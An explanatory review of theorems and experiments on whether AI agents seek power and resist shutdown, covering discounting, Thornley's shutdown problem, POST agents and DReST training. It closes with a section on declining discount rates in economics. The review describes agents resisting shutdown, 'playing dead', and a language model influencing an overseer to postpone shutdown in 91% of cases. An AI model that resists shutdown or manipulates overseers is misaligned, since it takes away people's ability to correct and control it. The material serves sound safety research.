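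### Counting is not the same as probability

Both papers count permutations and give each equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be much more likely to arise than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that designers may struggle to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks the theorems are of little use for predicting how any particular agent will behave, because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Thorstad compares this to a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of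 permutations that favour crime, but it hardly changes how likely the person is to commit a crime.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper by Thorstad (2024), argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about how people choose reward functions, so at most they show that designers need to exercise some judgement. To show that power-seeking is likely, one would also have to argue that designers' judgement will fail.

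Turner's (2024) memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* takes a similar view of counting arguments and lists both power-seeking papers as irrelevant examples of them. It compares counting arguments to an old worry about neural networks. Almost all functions that fit a network's training data give wrong answers on new data, so if training picked one at random, networks would almost never generalise. They often do generalise, because training strongly favours some functions over others, and counting the possible functions doesn't show which ones it favours.

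A majority of permutations can't be turned directly into a forecast of what a trained agent will do. If 16 of 24 reward functions favour waiting, the probability that the agent will wait could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. But the theorems do show that an agent doesn't need a built-in desire for power or survival to act as if it had one, because many ordinary goals are enough.

### From keeping options open to disempowering people

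Thorstad argues that even if agents tend to keep their options open, this falls well short of showing that they will pursue power until they permanently disempower humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires. For example, money helps with most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown explains why an agent already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place.

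Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that taking control from people could close off some of an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also proposes that designers could get around the theorems by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the agent can move between any two of these states in one step and the network is large enough, Dreamland contains a copy of the agent's other options. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland at every γ. If agents behaved this way, the danger would be easy to remove. If they instead treated Dreamland as another form of shutdown, the number of states would be a poor guide to their behaviour, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown would lose its support too.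 A defender could reasonably reply that states should count separately only if the agent's goals are likely to distinguish them, but this requires information about those goals, which the theorems were meant to do without.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what can be concluded about power-seeking without knowing agents' goals. Tarsney's agents maximise the expected utility of a final outcome, and delay in reaching it does not lower that utility. This makes them similarly indifferent to delay as the agents in Turner and colleagues' results for average reward. To represent ignorance about agents' goals, Tarsney assumes that every permutation of a utility function is equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that agents are almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

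An agent in one position has more power than in another, on Tarsney's account, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Whether it will choose the more powerful position depends on what "wider" means:

| The more powerful position offers | What an agent with unknown goals will choose |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | More power, with a probability above one half |
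| Everything the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities further in every direction | More power, almost certainly |
| A copy of everything the other offers, and more | More power, with a probability of at least one half |
| A copy of everything the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities further in every direction | More power, with a probability above one half |

The third row is the closest to Turner and colleagues' copies, and it allows a tie. Suppose one option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second option contains a copy of the first, with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and one more possibility. But the agent takes the first option if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second if it prefers outcome 2, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

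Often, neither position is more powerful in any of these senses. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of success instead of about 92%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of about 11%. The more popular option therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

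The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position, so many agents would accept considerable sacrifices or risks to reach it. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world where many parties hold power, none can dominate the rest, and trying to do so is dangerous. Patience would matter here too if the agents discounted the future, because many of the sacrifices needed to acquire power come before the benefits.

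One person can have power in this sense without leaving anyone else with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't defer to each other, because then one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it.

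## Patience and resistance to being shut down

An agent that is shut down loses every reward it would have collected afterwards. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step but faces shutdown at the next step and would earn nothing from then on. The rewards it would lose have a present value of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), so it would give up to that much immediate reward to keep running.

| γ | Most it would give up to prevent shutdown at the next step | To make that shutdown 10 percentage points less likely | To prevent a shutdown 100 steps away |
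|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99.9 | 905 |

A low γ does not remove the motive to resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if shutdown means zero reward from then on, an agent that maximises expected discounted return will refuse to shut down whenever continuing has a positive value. Patience matters when the agent must give up reward to resist. If disabling the off switch means giving up one step's reward, the agent gains by disabling it at any γ above 0.5. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.9 changes the agent's choice only if resisting means giving up between 9 and 999 steps' reward.

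Rewards can also favour shutdown. An agent that loses 1 at every step would accept an immediate loss of up to γ/(1−γ) to make someone shut it down. Designers could also offer a reward for shutting down. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 per step forever, which is worth 1/(1−γ), or shut down for a single reward of 20. With γ = 0.9, working forever is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 100, so the agent keeps working.

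Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, mention a high discount rate as one reason why an objective might encourage shutdown even if it doesn't reflect human values. They ask whether an agent that shuts down would still do so after a small change in its environment. They prove that if every policy within some distance of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that distance shuts down within N+1 steps on average. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

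### Goals that fit the training data

The power-seeking theorems count all reward functions, meaning all the ways of assigning rewards to states, but training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions that remain. They assume that the agent learns a reward function during training, which may differ from the one its designers used. A reward function is compatible with training if the agent's behaviour is optimal for it in the states the agent visited during training.

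Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level in the video game CoinRun. The agent could succeed in training by learning either to go to the coin or to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, the agent enters a new state where one action shuts it down by taking it to a terminal state and the others lead to further states. None of these states occurred in training, so training does not determine their rewards. All rewards are zero or positive, and the agent receives the terminal state's reward only once.

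The proof compares the terminal state with a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to with certainty. The discounted visit count, V, adds up the agent's visits to that state, weighting a visit at step t by γ^(t−1). If V is 5, going there and returning whenever possible is worth at least as much as five visits on the next step.

Let S be the reward for the terminal state and R the reward for the recurrent state. Shutting down is worth γS, and repeatedly visiting the recurrent state is worth at least γRV. Ignoring ties, if shutdown is optimal, S must be at least RV, so S is larger than R when V is above 1. If the two rewards are then swapped, shutting down is worth only γR, while repeatedly visiting the recurrent state is worth at least γSV, which is more. The swap therefore turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it.

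If there are n recurrent states with V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour avoiding it. By the counting argument for retargetable procedures, at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown.

Patience enters through V. If the agent first reaches a state at step k and can then stay there, V = γ^(k−1)/(1−γ).

| First reached at step | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.99 | V is above 1 if γ is above |
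|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 91 | about 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 37 | about 0.97 |

If the new situation contains one state of each kind, the theorem guarantees that at least 1/2 of the goals favour avoiding shutdown at low γ, at least 2/3 once γ passes 0.82, and at least 3/4 once it passes 0.97.

The true share can be much higher than these minimums. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a room that the agent can reach in one step and never has to leave, and the two available rewards are 10 and 1. If the room has the reward of 10, the agent always avoids shutdown. If the terminal state has the reward of 10, the agent shuts down only when 10 is more than 1/(1−γ), which means γ is below 0.9. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore jumps from one half to all at γ = 0.9, although the theorem guarantees only one half throughout.

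### What shutdown pays

The thresholds for V don't depend on the size of the rewards, unlike those for Turner and colleagues' average-reward results, because Krakovna and Kramar's terminal state gives its reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, as Thorstad describes it, the agent stays in the shutdown state permanently and so receives that state's reward at every step.

Whether shutdown gives its reward once or at every step can reverse a result. Suppose the agent can shut down now or walk to a room that it first reaches at step 10, with no rewards on the way. The room gives its reward at every step from then on. One option has a reward of 10 and the other has 9.99, and γ is 0.99. If shutdown also gives its reward at every step, the agent shuts down even if the room has the larger reward, because the walk reduces the room's value by about 9%. If shutdown gives its reward only once,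 the agent walks to the room even if shutdown has the larger reward.

The better model depends on whether the agent's goal covers what happens after shutdown. If the goal is a clean house, every clean day might count towards it, including days when the agent is switched off. An agent whose goal covers only its own actions has nothing to gain after shutdown.

### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

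Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind their result:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- γ is high enough.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The model also allows the agent's learned reward function to differ from the designers', but it uses the same discount factor γ for both. The agent could learn a different discount factor too.

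The proof also assumes that swapping rewards among the new states leaves a goal compatible with training. This holds if the agent could not have reached those states from the training environment. If it could have reached them but didn't, the swapped goal may not fit its behaviour, because a swap that makes those states more valuable might have led a patient agent to go to them during training.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before. Thorstad argues that current AI systems generalise similarly, because they learn features that familiar and new situations share. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations would then probably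 honour them in new ones.

In CoinRun, the agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. This shows that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but it doesn't support the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. Thorstad accepts the related concern that current training might include too few shutdown requests, but points out that the theorem does not establish this.

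### Thornley's three theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley analyses an agent's preferences without assuming that the agent maximises a discounted sum. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems suggest why such an agent is difficult to design.

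The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely, in each case without giving anything up. If six conditions hold, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause one when it prefers the outcome in which someone presses it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button as such.

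According to the second theorem, useful agents will usually have one preference or the other. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z) and complete (for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent). Even a tiny improvement to one option makes an exactly indifferent agent prefer that option.

Thornley's example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover 0 to 5 facts in either, so there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Because the long runs differ in value, the agent can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

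Interfering with a button usually takes time and resources, so the third theorem asks whether an agent would pay for it. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a course of events in which the agent achieves i of its goal early and j later. An agent is minimally patient if there is at least one such case in which two things are true:

- It would give up some amount e early to gain k times as much later, so it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩.
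- It would not take e more early if this cost it l times as much later, so it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

An agent that maximises discounted return prefers a later reward to one available a step earlier whenever the later reward is more than 1/γ times as large. At γ = 0.5 the later reward must be more than twice the earlier one, while at γ = 0.99 it need only be about 1% larger.

To prove the theorem, Thornley compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩, in which the agent achieves i and someone then shuts it down. Completeness leaves three possibilities. If the agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩, then by transitivity it also prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would sacrifice e early to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩, then it also prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would sacrifice e early to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A more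 patient agent will make a larger sacrifice for a given later gain.

Thornley again uses the example of an agent that discovers facts. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. If a shutdown at step 2 would stop it from discovering any facts then, the agent will give up the 50 facts at step 1 to prevent the shutdown and discover 101.

With discounting, this requires γ above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 the agent would forgo up to about 91 facts, and at γ = 0.99 up to about 100. The increase is small because the agent stands to lose the reward from only one later step. The amount an agent would forgo rises from 9 to 99 only if it expects to keep receiving reward for a long time.

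In the proof, the agent also gets more than survival for its sacrifice, because it gains ke on top of j. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a minimally patient agent would sacrifice e just to carry on as before.

### An agent that hears a request

Thorstad argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it has found but drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. A request is evidence that continuing could cause harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to defying them. Such an agent cares whether it manipulates the shutdown button after a request, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

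Thornley's objection to training an aversion to manipulation is that the aversion may be too narrow or too weak. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that its trainers punished, or it might meet an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh the aversion. Patience makes the second problem worse. An aversion to manipulating the button equivalent to losing 50 units of reward would deter an agent that values staying on at 9 units, but not a more patient agent that values it at 99.

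Thorstad replies that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. The difficulty of making an agent always do what people want doesn't show that it would do these things. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner but would never eat them.

Thorstad doesn't discuss the third theorem, which doesn't use the condition about manipulation. That theorem allows for an agent that would make sacrifices to cause its own shutdown. A request could make an agent behave this way by changing what it expects to happen if it continues.

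Impatience can make an agent less willing to shut down when the harm from continuing is delayed. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and learns from a shutdown request that, if it keeps running, it will cause damage in 100 steps. The agent counts that damage as a loss of 10,000. At γ = 0.9, the loss has a present value of only 0.27, compared with 9 for the future rewards, so the agent prefers to keep running. At γ = 0.99, the loss has a present value of about 3,660, far more than the 99 for the future rewards, so the agent accepts shutdown.

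### How much patience a useful agent needs

Thornley concludes that patience involves a trade-off, because an agent needs it to be useful but it also makes the agent willing to give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. An agent without even minimal patience would care only about the next step and, Thornley writes, would seem "to be flailing wildly".

A myopic agent is plausibly of little use for tasks that take many actions. A coffee-making robot gets no reward for walking to the kitchen unless it counts the coffee that comes later. But the number of actions depends on how designers divide up the task. A myopic program can be useful if its whole answer to a question counts as one action and people can judge the answer as soon as they see it.

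In the walk-or-stay example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step will walk 10 steps to double that reward only if γ is above about 0.933. An agent with that γ would give up about 14 units of reward to avoid shutdown. For a walk of 100 steps, γ must exceed about 0.993, and the agent would give up about 144. The amount of reward an agent would give up to stay on therefore grows roughly in proportion to how long it is willing to wait for a larger reward.

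A deadline limits how long a patient agent has reason to resist shutdown. If an agent doesn't discount at all but counts no rewards after step 100, it can still carry out a long plan within those 100 steps. If it receives a reward of 1 per step, it would give up as much as 99 in reward to avoid shutdown after the first step, but nothing to keep running after step 100. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents not to resist shutdown, cites a proposal of this kind by Dalrymple (2022), in which an agent's goal covers only a limited period and the agent prefers to shut down afterwards. Thornley's theorem would still apply before the deadline.

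Thornley suggests training impatient agents by giving higher reward for early results. This would work only if training with a low γ produced an agent that really was impatient, and if resisting shutdown always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to. Thornley says the key question is whether the second condition holds. People can meet that condition by increasing what the agent must give up to resist, as well as by making the agent less patient.

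### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness instead of patience. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer a life that earns more money to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad either is.

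People can lack preferences in a similar way. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so if the mint had chocolate chips, even though you always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you were indifferent between the two flavors, you would always choose the mint once it had chips. Thornley's proof of the third theorem fails for POST agents because they have no preference between ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ but are not indifferent between them either.

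With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between different lengths of life. For example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Choice | If shutdown comes after one step | If shutdown comes after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

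An agent that resists loses one paperclip at step 1, but it expects 1.8 paperclips in total, compared with 1.2 if it allows shutdown. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore resists. With discounting, resisting is better when γ is above 0.625. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better by one paperclip in both columns.

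POST agents do not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because either choice leaves some chance of every trajectory length. Thornley argues that a competent agent will always see its options this way, since it should never assign a possible length zero probability.

A neutral agent can still be patient about money. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can either take $1 at step 1 or invest and get $3 at step 2. There is a 1% chance of shutdown before step 2, whatever the agent does. Neutrality alone doesn't determine the choice, because taking the $1 is better for the shorter length and investing is better for the longer one. Thornley derives a stronger principle under which the agent adds together an action's values for the two lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar is worth the same in both, investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the $1 scores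 1 + 1, so the agent invests.

Discounting links patience to resistance to shutdown, because a high γ makes an agent willing both to wait for rewards and to give up reward to delay shutdown. POST is meant to separate the two, but an agent that ignores the probability of shutdown can choose an option that earns less on average. If the early payment were $2, taking it would score 2 + 2 = 4 and investing would score 3, so the agent would take the payment even though investing earns $2.97 on average. Designers could train the agent to give more weight to longer lives, but these weights would not change with the actual risk of shutdown.

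Neutrality doesn't prevent every kind of resistance. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. It might also create other agents that resist shutdown, although Thornley expects exact copies to be neutral too. Finally, it might treat survival after resisting as evidence that it is powerful enough to make far more paperclips. If it expected 10 paperclips in the lower right cell of the table instead of 2, neutrality would no longer rule out resisting. Thornley expects such cases to be uncommon, partly because surviving after resisting with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of the agent's power.

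### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward for training POST agents in simple gridworlds. The agent repeats a task several times, and each earlier choice of a trajectory length multiplies the reward for choosing it again by a number below 1. Because the agent can't tell which lengths it chose before, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within it. The discount in the method's name refers to this penalty for repetition, not to a discount for delay.

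In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds where pressing a button postponed shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by how randomly an agent chose between episode lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1 when there were two lengths. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

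On gridworlds they had not seen, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary agents trained with two algorithms. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

They also trained a small language model and gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to postpone shutdown. A version trained with an ordinary reward did this in 91% of cases, and the DReST version did in 47%. Because 47% is close to half, DReST training could have just made the model choose at random.

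The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test. The researchers trained two other language models with DReST and gave them 500 new prompts. In each, the model could make it more likely that it would be shut down later rather than earlier. Doing so would raise its expected score but lower its score for every possible length, as resisting does in the paperclip example.

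| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Training pushed both probabilities well below 0.5, whereas random choice alone would have moved them towards 0.5. This suggests that the models learned something closer to neutrality, although a fully neutral model would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown. Qwen also favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score for each length, as it should. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even then, which may mean it learned a general aversion to doing so. The prompts were short multiple-choice problems, and the researchers have yet to test DReST on agents that carry out long tasks.

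### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that DReST agents can score perfectly for usefulness while achieving much less than ordinary agents. In one gridworld, an agent has two steps, enough to collect only the nearer of two coins, but it can press a button to gain three more steps and collect both. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a fully neutral agent does so only half the time. The neutral agent still gets full marks for usefulness because it always collects as much as possible in the time it has chosen.

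The number of coins a neutral agent loses grows without limit as the longer run offers more. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages 50.5. If the neutral agent chooses evenly between two lengths, it never loses more than half of what it could have collected, but with ten lengths it could lose up to nine tenths.

Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and argues that whether they are worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is without the training. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They chose it because an agent that always maximised the number of coins would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. They plan to train agents for neutrality directly and then measure how well the agents pursue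 goals when the length of the run also counts.

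## Why economists argue for discount rates that decline with time

A constant γ reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each additional step of delay. Governments long used a constant discount rate in the same way, to compare the cost of a project such as a flood barrier with the damage it would prevent decades later. Since the late 1990s, many economists have argued for a discount rate that falls with delay, so that moving a benefit from year 200 to year 201 would reduce its present value by a smaller percentage than moving it from this year to next.

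### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. The other symbols are:

- δ, the rate of pure time preference, which is how fast the weight on people's wellbeing falls simply because they experience it later.
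- g, the growth rate of consumption per person.
- η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If η = 2, it does a quarter as much good.

*Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (Gluzberg and Katz, 2018) derives the rule by finding when a small investment breaks even. Let u′(c) be the benefit of an extra pound to someone who consumes c. Giving up £1 today lowers welfare by u′(c₀), and a payoff of D pounds after t years raises it by D × e^(−δt) × u′(c_t). The investment breaks even when 1/D = e^(−δt) × u′(c_t)/u′(c₀). If u′(c) = c^(−η) and consumption grows at the rate g, the right-hand side is e^(−(δ+ηg)t), so the discount rate is δ + ηg.

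The British Treasury long used δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, which give a discount rate of 2.5%. It added 1% for the risk of catastrophe, bringing the rate to 3.5%, as Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury.

### The dispute over pure time preference

The growth term ηg is included because later generations are expected to be richer. Pure time preference, δ, would apply even if they were no richer than we are. With δ = 1.5%, the wellbeing of someone living 100 years from now counts 22% as much as ours, and after 200 years, 5%. Ramsey thought δ should be zero. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

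The dispute became prominent in climate policy after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government called for large, early emissions cuts. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who favoured a more gradual start, attributed much of the difference between their recommendations to the discount rate.

| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of £1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
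| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,100 |

Stern agreed with Ramsey and kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. A δ of 0.1% corresponds to a risk of about 10% per century. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that r would match the returns people earn on investments. If capital earns 5.5%, he argued, a climate project that returns 1.4% leaves later generations worse off than ordinary investment would. Defenders of Stern reply that market returns reflect the choices of people alive now, mostly about their own lifetimes, so we can't infer from them what we owe to people not yet born.

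Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The rest comes from the growth term, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus.

Critics also object that a very low δ implies people should save an enormous share of their income. Suppose capital earns 4% a year however much people save, so that consumption grows at 4% times the share of income they save. With Stern's δ and η, the Ramsey rule requires consumption to grow 3.9% a year, so people would have to save 97.5% of their income. With η = 2, they would have to save about 49%. Someone who thinks δ should be near zero can therefore avoid the most extreme savings rates by choosing a higher η, but this also raises the discount rate in a growing economy.

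Freeman and Groom found few good estimates of how society as a whole values the future. They kept δ at 0.5%, based on the best available evidence and expert opinion.

### Weitzman's argument from uncertainty

If δ, η and g are constant, so is r, but nobody knows the right constant for the next few centuries. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that this uncertainty is itself a reason to use a declining rate.

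Suppose the true rate is constant but unknown, and that it is r_i with probability p_i. A pound received after t years has a present value of e^(−r_i t) if the rate is r_i, so its expected present value is

A(t) = Σ p_i e^(−r_i t)

The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that would give the same present value. Over the whole period, this average rate is −ln A(t)/t. The marginal rate, which applies to a little more delay after year t, is

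−A′(t)/A(t) = Σ p_i r_i e^(−r_i t) / Σ p_i e^(−r_i t)

The marginal rate is a weighted average of the possible rates. The weight on each rate is p_i e^(−r_i t), which shrinks fastest for the highest rates. As t grows, the lowest rate gets almost all the weight.

For example, suppose the rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal odds:

| Years | Expected discount factor | Discount factor at a constant 4% | Average rate | Marginal rate |
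|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.670 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 0.318 | 0.135 | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.184 | 0.018 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.0003 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

After 100 years, the discount factor is 0.368 at a 1% rate and 0.001 at a 7% rate, for an average of 0.184. This is ten times the discount factor at 4%, the average of the two rates. Almost all of the 0.184 comes from the 1% case, so raising the higher rate from 7% to 20% would make little difference. Even if the 1% rate had only a 10% probability, the marginal rate after 100 years would be 1.1%.

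The method makes little difference over short periods, as the first row of the table shows. *Weitzman discounting* (2019), an article on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, recommends it for analyses that cover 100 years or more.

Weitzman's result depends on persistent uncertainty. If a new coin toss chose between 1% and 7% every year, high-rate and low-rate years would largely cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would be 3.96% at every horizon. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Richard Newell and William Pizer, 2000) examined how persistent interest rates have been, using two centuries of American data. In one model, rates follow a random walk, so a change in one year carries over into all later years. Starting from 4%, the certainty-equivalent rate falls to about 2% after 100 years and 1% after 200. In the other model, rates tend to return to a long-run average, and the certainty-equivalent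 rate falls much less. The historical data fit both models about equally well.

### Gamma discounting

In 2001 Weitzman published a survey that asked economists which real interest rate governments should use for projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Weitzman treated each answer as a possible value of the true rate and approximated their spread with a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve over positive numbers with a long right tail.

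The expected discount factor is then (β/(β+t))^α, and the marginal rate is

r(t) = α/(β + t)

The two parameters are α = μ²/σ² and β = μ/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%, α is about 1.8 and β is about 44 years. The rate starts at 4% and falls to 2% by year 44, about 1.2% by year 100 and about 0.7% by year 200. Weitzman simplified this into a schedule of 4% for the first five years, 3% until year 25, 2% until year 75, 1% until year 300 and zero after that.

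The formula puts far more total weight on the future than a constant rate does. At a constant 4%, a payment of £1 a year forever is worth £25, giving an effective horizon of 25 years. With gamma discounting, the same payments are worth £57. If the standard deviation of the answers were as large as their mean, the value would be infinite, because the chance of a rate close to zero would be too high. Weitzman returned to this problem in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, where the expected cost of climate change grows without limit if there is any probability density, however small, near a pure time preference of zero.

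The right measure of uncertainty also depends on what the survey answers represent. Freeman and Groom argued in 2015 that the standard deviation is the wrong measure if the economists were all estimating the same fact, as Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) note in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*. If the 2,160 answers had independent errors, averaging them would leave an uncertainty of only about 0.06 percentage points, and the discount rate would still be 3.996% after 100 years. The standard deviation is appropriate if the answers express different value judgments, but then the formula combines people's preferences instead of describing uncertainty about a fact.

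### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that an equally natural calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose a project costs £1 now and pays £100 in 100 years, and the interest rate is again either 1% or 7%. Weitzman's method gives the payoff an expected present value of £18.40, so the project is well worth its cost.

Gollier compared future values instead. If people invested the £1 in the market, it would grow to £2.72 at 1% or £1,097 at 7%, an average of £550. The project pays only £100, so it looks like a bad investment. The certainty-equivalent rate is then ln(550)/100, or 6.3%, and it rises towards 7% as the horizon lengthens. Weitzman's method accepts any project that pays more than £5.42 after 100 years, while Gollier's requires £550.

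Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Both calculations had treated a pound as equally valuable whether the rate turned out to be high or low. But people who save at 7% for a century end up much richer than people who save at 1%, so an extra pound does them less good.

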